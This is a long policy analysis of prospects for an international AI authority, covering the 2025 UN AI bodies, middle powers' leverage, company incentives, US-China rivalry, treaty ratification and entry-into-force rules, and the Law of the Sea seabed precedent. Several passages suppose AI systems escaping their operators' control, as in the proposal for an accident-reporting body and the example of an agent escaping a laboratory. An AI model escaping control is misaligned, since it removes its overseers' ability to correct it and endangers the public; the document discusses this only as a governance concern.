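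The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI on 26 August 2025 (潘, 2025, *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*). Neither can give orders to states or companies. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and presents yearly reports at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Meetings of the Dialogue are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

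Governments' aims differed widely in the debate on that resolution. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted fair access to AI and full participation for developing countries, and insisted on respect for sovereignty. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, valued the new bodies for sharing knowledge and building skills. The signatories of the 2026 call were more worried about dangerous models, but they also asked for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing. Without such access, many developing countries would have little reason to prefer the signatories' institution to the one in Shanghai.

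Middle powers have some leverage over the two leading states through the chipmaker TSMC and its Dutch supplier ASML. So far, middle powers have used it alongside the United States to restrict China. Using it against the United States would be much harder, because these governments rely on American military protection and the chip industry relies on American companies for tools and designs.

Other governments have a more practical source of influence in access to their markets. If the European Union, Canada and Australia all refused to admit a frontier model until an independent evaluator had tested it, an American company that wanted customers there would have to submit to the test, whether or not the United States had joined an international body. If they all used the same test, the company could take it once. But the rule would cover only models sold in those markets, so it would miss any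 that a company kept for its own research or supplied to an army. A government that badly needed a model might also waive the test.

The leading states can also deal with the middle powers one at a time. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) carries a headline reporting that the United States relaxed its AI chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates after Emirati support in the Iran conflict. The Emirates also signed the September call. A government that can get chips through its friendship with the United States has less need of an authority to supply them, and it will hesitate to join a campaign to make the United States accept one. Middle powers could probably found an institution without the United States and China, and could give it useful work in testing, but they are poorly placed to force either country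 to join.

### The companies

Companies face much the same problem as governments, because one that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. They may be unable to arrange a joint slowdown themselves, since competition law in many countries restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. A company that wants to slow down therefore has a reason to ask governments for a common rule.

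According to Hindustan Times, the signatories of the September call cited warnings from technology executives and scientists that AI could advance faster than society can manage the risks. Company leaders also joined in the commitments that Macron announced in Paris. Neither the executives' warnings nor these commitments go as far as accepting an international body that could refuse companies permission to train AI models.

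Leading companies that support restraint can be accused of trying to protect themselves from competitors. The accusation is plausible because testing costs about the same whatever the size of the company. If the required tests cost $50 million, they add 1 per cent to the cost of a $5 billion training programme and 50 per cent to that of a $100 million one. A limit on training compute could also preserve the present ranking of companies.

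An authority can reduce the first problem by exempting smaller models, as most proposals do, or by paying for the tests with fees on the largest developers. The second is harder to avoid, but it might also make a halt tolerable to the American government, which wants its companies to stay ahead. A rule can serve incumbents and still make everyone safer, so the companies' motives do not determine whether it is a good rule. A more useful test is whether it would stop incumbents from doing something they want to do, which voluntary promises by companies or governments seldom do.

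### Rivalry and the fear of losing control

Many people conclude from this record that the United States and China are too hostile to join any international AI authority. Both governments expect AI to bring military and economic power. The country in the lead will not reveal its methods to its rival, which will not agree to remain behind. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy either government would expose what both most want to hide. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi, which suggests that the competition continues even around a friendly summit.

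Others reply that the two countries share a danger, because a very powerful model that nobody can control could harm both, whichever country built it. Governments that disagree about much else might therefore cooperate on this risk, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on some nuclear dangers. Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control, and Trump has said that AI has harmful elements that need careful management.

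These statements show less common ground than they seem to, because a government may fear its rival's AI much more than its own. In November Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. A government that thinks this way will respond to danger by developing AI faster, because only the fear of losing control of its own systems gives it a reason to slow down.

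Whether a government keeps developing advanced AI can depend on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose it values the advantage from its next model at 20 and a catastrophe at a loss of 1,000. If it puts the chance that its own model will cause the catastrophe at 1 per cent, the expected loss is 10 and it goes ahead. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is 50 and it should stop. Experts could argue for years about which estimate is right. A serious accident in its own laboratories could move a government from the lower estimate to the higher one much faster than a treaty conference could.

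So far both governments have acted as if they accept the lower estimate, or have not made one. Neither has agreed to limit its companies' training for the sake of safety, and the incident channel involves no such limit. The record of 2025 and 2026 therefore supports the view that rivalry prevents an authority with strong powers.

The case is stronger for a narrow authority concerned only with accidents. Such a body might require the United States and China to report any case in which an AI system escaped its operators' control, and then send a joint technical team to examine the evidence. This would give it a little legal power over frontier AI. It would not need to see training methods unless an incident occurred, so the country ahead in AI would reveal less than under regular inspection. It would also not address the chip dispute. Both governments have already accepted its purpose by agreeing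 to the channel.

An authority of this kind could give the two sides practice in checking each other's claims, which they would need before accepting anything stronger. It would not prevent the first disaster, and a government might still conceal an embarrassing accident. The first signs of progress would be laws in both countries requiring companies to report accidents, and an agreement on which accidents the governments must report to each other.

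## Ratification and entry into force

Even a body that dealt only with AI accidents would need each government's legal consent. An American president can give that consent in three main ways, which differ in how many politicians must agree and in what the agreement can require of a company. A later president can probably end an agreement made in any of these ways.

### How the United States consents

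The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present approve it. With all 100 present, 34 can block it. The Senate can also attach conditions, and the president must accept them or give up on ratifying. American lawyers usually reserve the word "treaty" for agreements approved this way, though international law counts other binding international agreements as treaties too (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*, Congressional Research Service).

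American courts cannot enforce many treaties, even after the Senate approves them, until both houses of Congress pass a law to implement them. A treaty requiring licences for large training runs would almost certainly need such a law, because Congress would have to choose a regulator and set penalties. The House of Representatives does not vote on treaties, but it could refuse to pass the law, leaving the United States bound by a treaty that the country could not carry out.

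The second route, a congressional-executive agreement, needs a majority in both houses, as an ordinary law does. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the World Trade Organization this way. Senators can usually hold up an ordinary bill unless 60 of them vote to end debate, so in practice this route needs about seven fewer Senate votes than a treaty does. Its larger advantage is that Congress can approve the agreement and pass the domestic law it needs in one bill.

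The American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* describes the prevailing view that a congressional-executive agreement can replace a treaty in every case. No court has confirmed this, and some scholars argue that arms control agreements in particular must go to the Senate. A 1961 law generally bars the government from agreeing to limit its forces or weapons in a "militarily significant manner" without either a treaty or further legislation. Both houses of Congress approved the 1972 American-Soviet missile freeze, a five-year stopgap. But when the Senate later approved several arms treaties, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties. A limit on training compute that covered the armed forces would probably face this objection. Exempting the armed forces might avoid it, but would leave out some of the models other governments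 fear most.

A president can also make an agreement alone, as Richard Nixon did in 1973 to end American participation in the Vietnam War. This is quick, but it gives the president no new powers. A president could promise to tell China when an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory, since dealing with foreign governments is part of the job, but could not force the laboratory to report the escape unless an existing law allowed it.

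A president can end an agreement of this third kind as easily as he made it. Presidents claim much the same power over the other two kinds. The Justice Department advised in 2018 that Donald Trump could withdraw the United States from NAFTA without asking Congress, because the law approving it did not restrict withdrawal. No court tested the advice. The Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

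Congress can at least slow a president's withdrawal from an international agreement. When it approved membership of the World Health Organization in 1948, it required a year's notice before withdrawal. Donald Trump gave notice in 2020, but Joe Biden cancelled it before the notice period ended. In 2023 Congress barred any president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a new law. A law approving an AI agreement could include a similar clause, though nobody knows whether the courts would enforce it. Without such a clause, the two-thirds Senate vote required to join a treaty makes joining hard but does little to prevent withdrawal.

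### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections, opened for signature in January 1993. It was to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. President Bill Clinton's government put off a Senate vote in September 1996 because it expected to lose. Hungary then became the 65th country to ratify on 31 October, which set the start date at 29 April 1997.

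If the United States was not a party by that date, it would have no seat on the first Executive Council and no Americans among the first inspectors. American companies would also face restrictions on trade in some chemicals, so the chemical industry's main association lobbied for the treaty. On 24 April the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

The US Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention. One bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. In 1998, Congress also allowed the president to refuse an inspection that threatened national security. Senators who would not let a chemical sample leave the country are unlikely to let foreign inspectors take away an AI company's code. Every such exemption also gives other governments an excuse to claim their own.

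The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. On 13 October 1999, 48 US senators voted to ratify it, 51 voted against, and one voted "present". It would have needed 67 votes if all 100 senators had voted. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small tests, and feared that without testing the United States could not be sure its own weapons still worked.

Party rivalry contributed to both votes, but the treaties also differed in what they required of the United States. It had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so the chemical weapons treaty mostly bound other countries to do the same. The test ban would have stopped it from testing nuclear weapons, which many senators thought it might need to do. A limit on frontier training is closer to the test ban in this respect.

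### Climate: a Senate warning and a way round it

The US Senate gave unanimous consent to the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which set no binding limits on any country's emissions. In July 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate such limits in Kyoto, the Senate passed a resolution by 95 votes to 0. It said the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions unless developing countries accepted scheduled limits in the same period.

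The resolution had no legal force, but it showed that a treaty without limits on China and India had no chance of 67 votes. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, limited only industrial countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Senators could easily make the same demand about AI and refuse any limit on American companies that did not also bind Chinese companies from the same day.

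Negotiators wrote the 2015 Paris Agreement so that President Barack Obama could join it without a Senate vote. The Senate committee that recommended the 1992 climate convention had said it expected presidents to submit any later agreement with binding targets to the Senate. The Paris Agreement therefore lets each country choose its own target and creates no legal duty to reach it. The binding duties are mainly procedural, such as submitting a plan and reporting on progress. On the last day of the talks, American officials noticed that one sentence said rich countries "shall" cut emissions across their whole economies, and they had the word changed to "should".

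Obama relied partly on the 1992 convention for his authority to join the Paris Agreement, as Biden did later, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave, but a party had to wait three years before giving notice and another year before leaving. The United States therefore remained a party until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Biden rejoined on 19 February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, as 21st Century Chronicle reported. That November, 18 members of the House went to the climate conference in Türkiye to argue for a return, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

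On 7 January 2026 Trump went further than in his first term by ordering withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the 1992 convention itself, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). The Senate's unanimous consent in 1992 did not prevent it. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's original consent would still be enough.

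An AI agreement modelled on the Paris Agreement could probably get American consent quickly under a willing president, but it would have to leave out binding limits on training. The president would also have no Senate-approved AI treaty to build on. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, suggest starting with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols, but including specific rules wherever states already agree. If the Senate approved such a convention with a duty to report accidents, later presidents could agree on the reporting procedures without returning to the Senate, but a protocol that limited training would probably still need a new vote.

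### China and the European Union

In China, the government negotiates treaties and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones. The Committee does not reject agreements that the Communist Party leadership wants, which is one reason China could ratify the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization within four months. But the leadership can also leave a treaty unratified indefinitely, as it has with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996.

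Chinese negotiators have less assurance than American negotiators that the other side will ratify a signed agreement and stay in it. If Xi Jinping wants an agreement and signs it, China will probably ratify it. An American president may sign in good faith but fail to get 67 votes in the Senate, or a successor may withdraw after ratification. China might reasonably refuse to give up anything irreversible, such as chips, until the United States has ratified the agreement and passed the necessary laws.

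In the European Union, the European Commission usually negotiates for the member states. Their governments then approve the result, often by a weighted majority, and the European Parliament must consent to most important agreements. Parliament approved the Council of Europe's AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If an agreement also covers powers the member states have kept, all 27 normally have to ratify it too. National security is one of those powers, so an agreement creating an authority that could inspect military data centres would probably need all 27 ratifications as well as the Union's own.

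### Whose ratification brings a treaty into force

A treaty can require ratification by a certain number of states, by specific named states, or by states that together account for a certain share of some activity before it enters into force.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states, all of which had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated, have ratified it. Almost 180 states have ratified it, but thirty years after it opened for signature it is still not in force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. India had objected to being on the list. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, pointing out that the United States had never ratified.

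To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 states, including enough industrial countries to account for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent, so the other industrial countries could still reach the threshold without it. But once the United States had refused to ratify, Russia's share of about 17 per cent gave it an effective veto, because the remaining countries could reach only about 47 per cent. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Many observers saw the two decisions as a bargain.

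The choice is easier to see with a hypothetical AI treaty. State A has 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, state B has 15 per cent, and a hundred other states have 0.15 per cent each.

| Rule for entry into force | States that could satisfy it | Their share of compute | States with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 states | 60 of the small states | 9 per cent | None |
| 55 states with 75 per cent of compute | A and 54 small states | 78.1 per cent | A |
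| 55 states with 86 per cent of compute | A, B and 53 small states | 92.95 per cent | A and B |
| 55 states, including A and B by name | A, B and 53 small states | 92.95 per cent | A and B |

Under the first rule, the treaty could enter into force without affecting 91 per cent of the world's computing power. Under the second, A could block the treaty but could also be bound by it while B was not. A's legislature might therefore refuse to ratify before B did, much as the American Senate refused to accept limits without China in 1997.

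The last two rules give the same result at first but can give different results as countries build data centres. Suppose the state with the third-largest share grows to 15 per cent, while A falls to 60, B to 14 and the rest to 11. The others then have only 85 per cent without it, so the 86 per cent rule gives it a veto too. The rule that names only A and B does not, even though the treaty may no longer work without that state. The Kyoto negotiators kept the shares fixed by using figures from 1990. Fixed figures for AI would soon be badly wrong, but current ones would require an honest count of every country's chips, and a government might overstate its own to gain a veto.

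Requiring both A and B to ratify before the treaty takes effect assures each that it will not be bound alone. The requirement gives them less additional power than it seems to, because either could already defeat the treaty's purpose by staying out. The main drawback is that one refusal also stops everyone else from starting useful work. Drafters could avoid this by dividing the treaty into two stages. Sixty ratifications would create the authority, which could then hire inspectors and collect accident reports, but the limits on training would apply only once A and B had both ratified. The 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America is a partial precedent. It set demanding conditions for entry into force but let each state waive them for itself, and most did.

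### How long it takes

The wait between signature and entry into force has varied from months to decades. Scher and colleagues cite a yearly fall of two-thirds in the computation needed for a model of a given ability. The last column below shows how many times less computation would be needed, at that rate, by the time each treaty took effect.

| Treaty | Signed or opened for signature | In force | Wait | Reduction in computation needed |
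|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | April 2016 | November 2016 | 6 months | 1.8 times |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | October 1956 | July 1957 | 9 months | 2.3 times |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | June 1992 | December 1993 | 19 months | 5.6 times |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | March 1985 | September 1988 | 3 years 6 months | 47 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months | 110 times |
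| Kyoto Protocol | March 1998 | February 2005 | 6 years 11 months | 2,000 times |
| Test ban | September 1996 | Not in force | More than 30 years | |

If states signed a treaty limiting training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and it took seven years to enter into force, as the Kyoto Protocol did, a training run within the limit could by then produce a model that would have required 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at signing. This estimate is uncertain, and progress may not continue at the assumed rate for seven years. But if progress is close to that rate, drafters should let the authority set the limit when the treaty takes effect instead of fixing it in the text.

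The Paris Agreement shows that a nearly global treaty can enter into force in six months. It required 55 parties with 55 per cent of global emissions to join, and no single country had enough emissions to block it. The United States and China, which together had about 38 per cent, joined on the same day in September 2016. Other governments hurried because they wanted the Agreement in force before the American election that November. The Agreement also required governments to change little, so an AI treaty with strict limits would probably take longer.

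A treaty may not enter into force even after both legislatures approve it. The American Senate approved START II, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, in 1996, and the Russian parliament approved it in 2000. But Russia made its approval conditional on American consent to related agreements on missile defence, which the Senate never gave. Wasil and colleagues note that the treaty never entered into force.

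### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Provisional application can remove much of this delay. In September 2013 Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to apply it at once. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, two weeks before the Convention became binding on Syria. But the United States had threatened to bomb the country, and few governments will open their laboratories that fast without such a threat.

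Provisional arrangements can also last. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed much of world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, but its members only ever applied it provisionally. They agreed to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. Mulligan reports that the United States and Cuba have provisionally applied a sea boundary since the late 1970s by renewing an agreement every two years. The Senate received the permanent treaty in 1978 and had not approved it by 2023.

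These arrangements lasted partly because governments could carry them out under existing laws, whereas an AI authority would soon need new laws. An American president could exchange accident reports with China, or give an international register the information about chips that the government already collected, but could not provisionally give Chinese inspectors a right to enter a private data centre. The 1961 law would probably also stop the president from provisionally limiting military systems.

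Provisional application is easy to end, so it is a weak basis for steps that are hard to reverse. It can still have serious legal consequences. Russia signed an energy investment treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally until 2009 without ratifying it. Arbitrators later ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion under the treaty, and Russia fought the award in court for years. Governments that remember the case may be slower to agree to apply a treaty provisionally.

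Provisional application of an AI treaty would therefore suit reporting and preparation better than limits on training. States can also prepare without applying any of the treaty. In the four years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, a commission in The Hague recruited and trained inspectors so that they could begin work soon afterwards. AI inspectors would need similar preparation, and a government can fund it without deciding whether to accept inspections.

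### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024, but the treaty has not yet entered into force. It requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

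By 23 October 2026 the Convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The Union took twenty months to do so. Because the Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, the Convention still needed ratification by three member states and any one other signatory. If the last of these ratifications had arrived on 10 December 2026, the Convention would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

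The delay is not mainly due to overly strict obligations, since a company could train a frontier model of any size without breaching the Convention. The European Union plans to apply the Convention to companies through the AI law it passed in 2024. Other parties can either apply its principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Villalobos and Maas criticise its exceptions for national security, defence and work done before a system is deployed, and find that most of its duties duplicate existing international law.

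*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the slow ratification. He calls the Convention "expressive hard law" because governments gain a reputation for supporting binding rules as soon as they sign, while the bodies that would interpret the rules and monitor compliance have not started work. Once governments have that reputation, they have little reason to ratify quickly. Parliamentary procedure also slows ratification, and some governments may not want the bodies to start work.

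## The Law of the Sea: the seabed authority of 1982 and why it was refused

The Convention on the Law of the Sea, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1982, required much more of governments than the Council of Europe's AI convention, which still needs ratifications despite requiring little. Part XI of the 1982 convention put the entire future industry of deep-sea mining under an international authority that would also own a mining company. The United States refused to sign, and in 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules, largely to bring in the industrial countries. The seabed authority is one of the closest precedents for the plan to found an AI authority first and improve its terms later.

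### Metals that belonged to nobody

Potato-shaped lumps of ore called nodules lie on parts of the seabed about five kilometres deep. They contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Odunton (2012), then head of the seabed authority, recalled that interest in these metals was growing by the 1960s.

Many nodules lie beyond national waters, where no government could grant a mining licence that others had to respect. A company could argue that freedom of the seas let it gather nodules, much as it could catch fish. But Carlyle Maw, a former legal adviser to the State Department, pointed out in *Comment* (1983) that nobody seriously claimed a right to keep others off a site. A company that had spent years surveying a site needed that right, so the miners also stood to gain from a treaty.

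Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, raised the question of the seabed at the United Nations in November 1967. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), he acknowledged that some delegations had reacted with astonishment or even suspicion. Two years later the General Assembly called for a halt to seabed mining until an international system existed. In 1970 it adopted a declaration, which the United States voted for, calling the seabed beyond national waters "the common heritage of mankind" (quoted in Goldie, *The Common Heritage of Mankind*, 2024).

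The phrase means at least that no state may take the seabed for itself and that all should share in the benefits. Many developing countries took it to mean that everyone owned the nodules jointly and that an international body should manage them. James Malone, the chief American negotiator, rejected that reading in *The United States and the Law of the Sea After UNCLOS III* (1983), arguing that the seabed's wealth would be worthless without the people who worked to extract it.

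The conference that began in 1973 also had to settle who controlled the waters above the seabed, and the American government cared most about its navy. In June 1982 Paul Bremer sent the White House an interagency report explaining the bargain (*Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Bremer)*). Many coastal states wanted a territorial sea of twelve nautical miles, while the United States recognised only three. A twelve-mile limit would put some 115 straits within territorial waters, where submarines would have to surface and aircraft would need permission to fly. The United States would accept twelve miles in exchange for free passage through the straits, including underwater and in the air. Coastal states would also control the fish and minerals within 200 miles of their shores.

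Governments negotiated all this as one package, and the Convention permits almost no reservations. A government that wanted a treaty right to pass through the straits therefore had to accept the mining rules too.

### How Part XI would have worked

If the United States had joined under the text that the United Nations conference adopted, an American company that wanted to mine nodules would have needed its government's sponsorship and would have paid $500,000 to apply.

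The company would have to propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal value, and hand over its survey data on both. The seabed authority would keep one part for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise, and the applicant could mine the other. The applicant would not know which part it would lose, so it would have good reason to divide the area fairly, but it would have to survey two sites to get one.

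The company would also have to promise to license its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy something equally good on the open market. This duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. If the company used another firm's specialised equipment, it would have to get a similar promise from that firm or stop using the equipment.

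Part XI also limited the total amount of nickel that seabed mines could produce, to protect developing countries that mined the same metals on land. For up to twenty years after mining began, the ceiling would equal the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before mining, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. If the world used 600,000 tonnes a year at the start of those five years, and consumption grew by 3 per cent annually, the ceiling in the first year of mining would be about 108,000 tonnes. The treaty reserved 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise. The remaining 70,000 would be enough for one and a half mines of the largest permitted size, 46,500 tonnes, but five groups of companies were already preparing to mine. American companies led two of these groups and had large stakes in two more.

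The company would pay $1 million a year from the day its contract took effect, even before it mined anything. Once production began, it could either pay the authority 5 per cent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 per cent after that, or pay a smaller charge plus a share of its profits. That share started at 35 per cent and, once the company had recovered its costs, could reach 70 per cent on the most profitable part of the business.

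Every member state would have one vote in the Assembly, which would set general policy by a two-thirds majority. A Council of 36 would approve mining plans and run the authority's affairs. It would include four large consumers or importers of the metals, four of the eight largest investors in seabed mining, four large exporters, and six developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked ones. The other 18 seats would balance the world's regions. Each Council member would have one vote, and decisions would need a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or the absence of any formal objection, depending on the subject.

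Article 155 provided for a review conference fifteen years after commercial mining began. Members would spend five years seeking agreement on any changes. If they failed, three-quarters of them could adopt amendments. A year after three-quarters of members had ratified an amendment, it would bind every member, including those that had refused it.

### The American objections

When Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, the treaty was nearly complete. A week before a session at which delegates from 158 countries hoped to finish it, his government announced that it would first review the whole text. It then dismissed its acting chief negotiator (Multinational Monitor, *Law of the Sea*, 1981). In January 1982 Reagan set six objectives and promised to support ratification if the conference met them (Reagan Library, 1982). On 9 July he announced that the United States would not sign and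 listed what he still found unacceptable (Reagan Library, 1982).

Two of his complaints were mainly about money. He said that Part XI would deter mining, which is a fair criticism of the production ceiling and the fees. He also said that it gave future miners no assured access. The authority would have had to approve most applications that met its rules, but it could refuse one from a country that already held a large share of the sites. The ceiling could also leave an approved mine without permission to produce, and reserved sites would have priority for that permission if fewer of them than ordinary sites were in use. Malone predicted that nobody would invest on these terms without heavy government subsidies.

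Two more complaints were about control. Reagan wanted a decision rule that reflected American interests and financial contributions. In the Assembly, the country that paid the largest share of the budget would have the same vote as the smallest member. The United States would have more power in the Council, where it had won a seat for as long as it was the largest consumer of the metals. It could block new mining regulations there alone because they required consensus. But to block decisions that needed a three-quarters majority, it would need nine allies if all 36 members voted. The rules also guaranteed the Soviet bloc two of the eight seats for consumers and investors.

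Reagan's other complaint about control was that amendments could bind the United States without its approval, and so without the Senate's. The objection was sound in principle, though the danger was distant. An amendment under article 155 needed the approval of three-quarters of the members, or 120 in a treaty with 160. There were more than 120 developing countries, so they could have rewritten the mining system without any industrial country's consent. But if mining had begun in 1990, an amendment could not have taken effect before 2011, and it would not have changed existing contracts. The United States could also have left the Convention on a year's notice, though it would also have given up its treaty rights in the straits.

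The duty to share technology would require the company to equip a competitor, though at a commercial price. American officials feared that other treaties would copy the idea. They also objected to clauses that let the authority share its income with peoples who were not yet independent, because national liberation movements might receive the money.

Malone's concern about precedent went further. Developing countries were campaigning for a New International Economic Order, which would redistribute the world's wealth, and he said that senior conference officials already wanted to apply the same principle to Antarctica and outer space. Doug Bandow, a former deputy American representative at the conference, called the treaty an "avaricious grab" in a 1982 letter now in the Reagan Library. Negotiators could have answered complaints about money with lower fees or a higher ceiling, and complaints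 about control with different voting rules, but they had nothing to offer anyone who objected to an international body allocating the seabed at all.

### The vote, and why the majority went ahead

The conference had hoped to adopt the Convention by consensus. According to UN Photo (1982), it voted on 30 April 1982 at the request of the United States. The result was 130 in favour and 4 against, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting against, but mining was not their main reason. According to JTA's *Israel and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea*, Israel's delegate objected to the standing the Convention gave the Palestine Liberation Organization. Turkey and Venezuela were mainly concerned about maritime boundaries.

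The industrial countries were divided over the treaty. Britain, West Germany, Italy and most of the Soviet bloc abstained. France, Canada and Japan voted in favour, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982), which opposed the treaty, noted. Reagan pointed out that the countries that had voted against it or abstained produced more than 60 per cent of the world's economic output.

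Developing countries accepted a text that the main mining country would refuse because they expected mining to begin soon and metal prices to be high. If they had been right, companies would have needed secure sites and pressed their governments to join, and the authority would have had a large income to share. The production ceiling makes sense only if they expected mining soon, since an industry decades away would not threaten their exports. They also had enough votes to adopt the text, as they were a large majority at the conference, and sixty ratifications would bring the treaty into force.

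They also had some reason to expect the United States to give way eventually. Its negotiators had helped write the text under earlier presidents, and its navy wanted the rules on straits. The conference's president, Tommy Koh of Singapore, said he was "both surprised and disappointed" by the American vote, according to Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982).

Each side blamed the other for the failure to compromise. The report Bremer sent accused the developing countries of refusing to negotiate seriously on any major American concern. Maw replied that the United States had ruined any chance of a last-minute deal by recruiting allies against the treaty in the closing days. Eleven mostly smaller industrial countries, including Canada, Australia and the Nordic states, offered compromises that also failed.

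Early seabed mining was already doubtful. Reagan said in July 1982 that demand did not justify it, and Maw did not expect a dispute over American mining rights in his listeners' lifetimes. The United States therefore gave up little income by staying out.

The United States probably did not have to give up much at sea by rejecting the treaty either. Malone argued that its navigation rights came from customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Maw answered that a government cannot turn a treaty clause into custom by declaring it custom, but he agreed that ships kept whatever rights they had before. In March 1983 Reagan claimed a 200-mile economic zone for the United States, although it had rejected the treaty that set out such zones. The treaty package was a weak inducement to join because the other governments could not easily withhold the parts that the United States wanted.

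### Mining claims outside the treaty

The United States had prepared an alternative before Reagan took office. In June 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a law that let the government license American companies to explore the deep seabed, and later to mine it, until an acceptable treaty took effect. The law claimed no American sovereignty over the seabed, and foreign companies did not have to respect the licences.

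American companies therefore needed other governments to recognise their sites. On 2 September 1982 the United States, Britain, West Germany and France agreed to consult one another before issuing licences and to encourage companies to settle overlapping claims. In August 1984 eight industrial states, now including Japan, agreed not to license mining on sites that another of them had already licensed. The United States issued four exploration licences that year.

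Reagan's advisers privately doubted that this would be enough. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige expected most American miners to move under foreign flags if key countries joined the Convention and it took effect. Richard Darman, a White House aide, said the United States had "no practical choice of going it alone". Malone later wrote that American companies supported the refusal to sign. This is compatible with Baldrige's forecast, because a company may dislike a treaty and still need the secure title it offers.

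In October 1982 Reagan sent Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, to persuade allied governments to reject the treaty, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. call to reject Sea Treaty* reported. Britain and West Germany did not sign, but France and Japan did.

The treaty's supporters meanwhile set up a Preparatory Commission, which first met in March 1983 to write detailed mining rules. It could also register early investors and reserve sites for them before the Convention took effect. The conference had designed this arrangement for the five existing groups of companies, then opened it to investors from Japan, the Soviet Union and some developing countries, including India. By the end of 1987 the commission had registered investors from India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union. France and Japan thus had a place in both systems. Malone saw no point in joining the commission, because it had to follow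 the Convention's text, including the clauses that the United States opposed.

Neither system could give a company a title that every country recognised. This did little immediate harm because nobody was ready to mine.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

Several proposals for an AI authority share features with Part XI. A joint international laboratory would resemble the Enterprise, and a duty to share models would resemble the transfer of mining technology. The draft treaty on the website for If Anyone Builds It would let a majority of its council send inspectors into the United States over the US government's objection. The 1982 vote suggests that a large majority of countries could adopt such a treaty and the United States could still refuse it.

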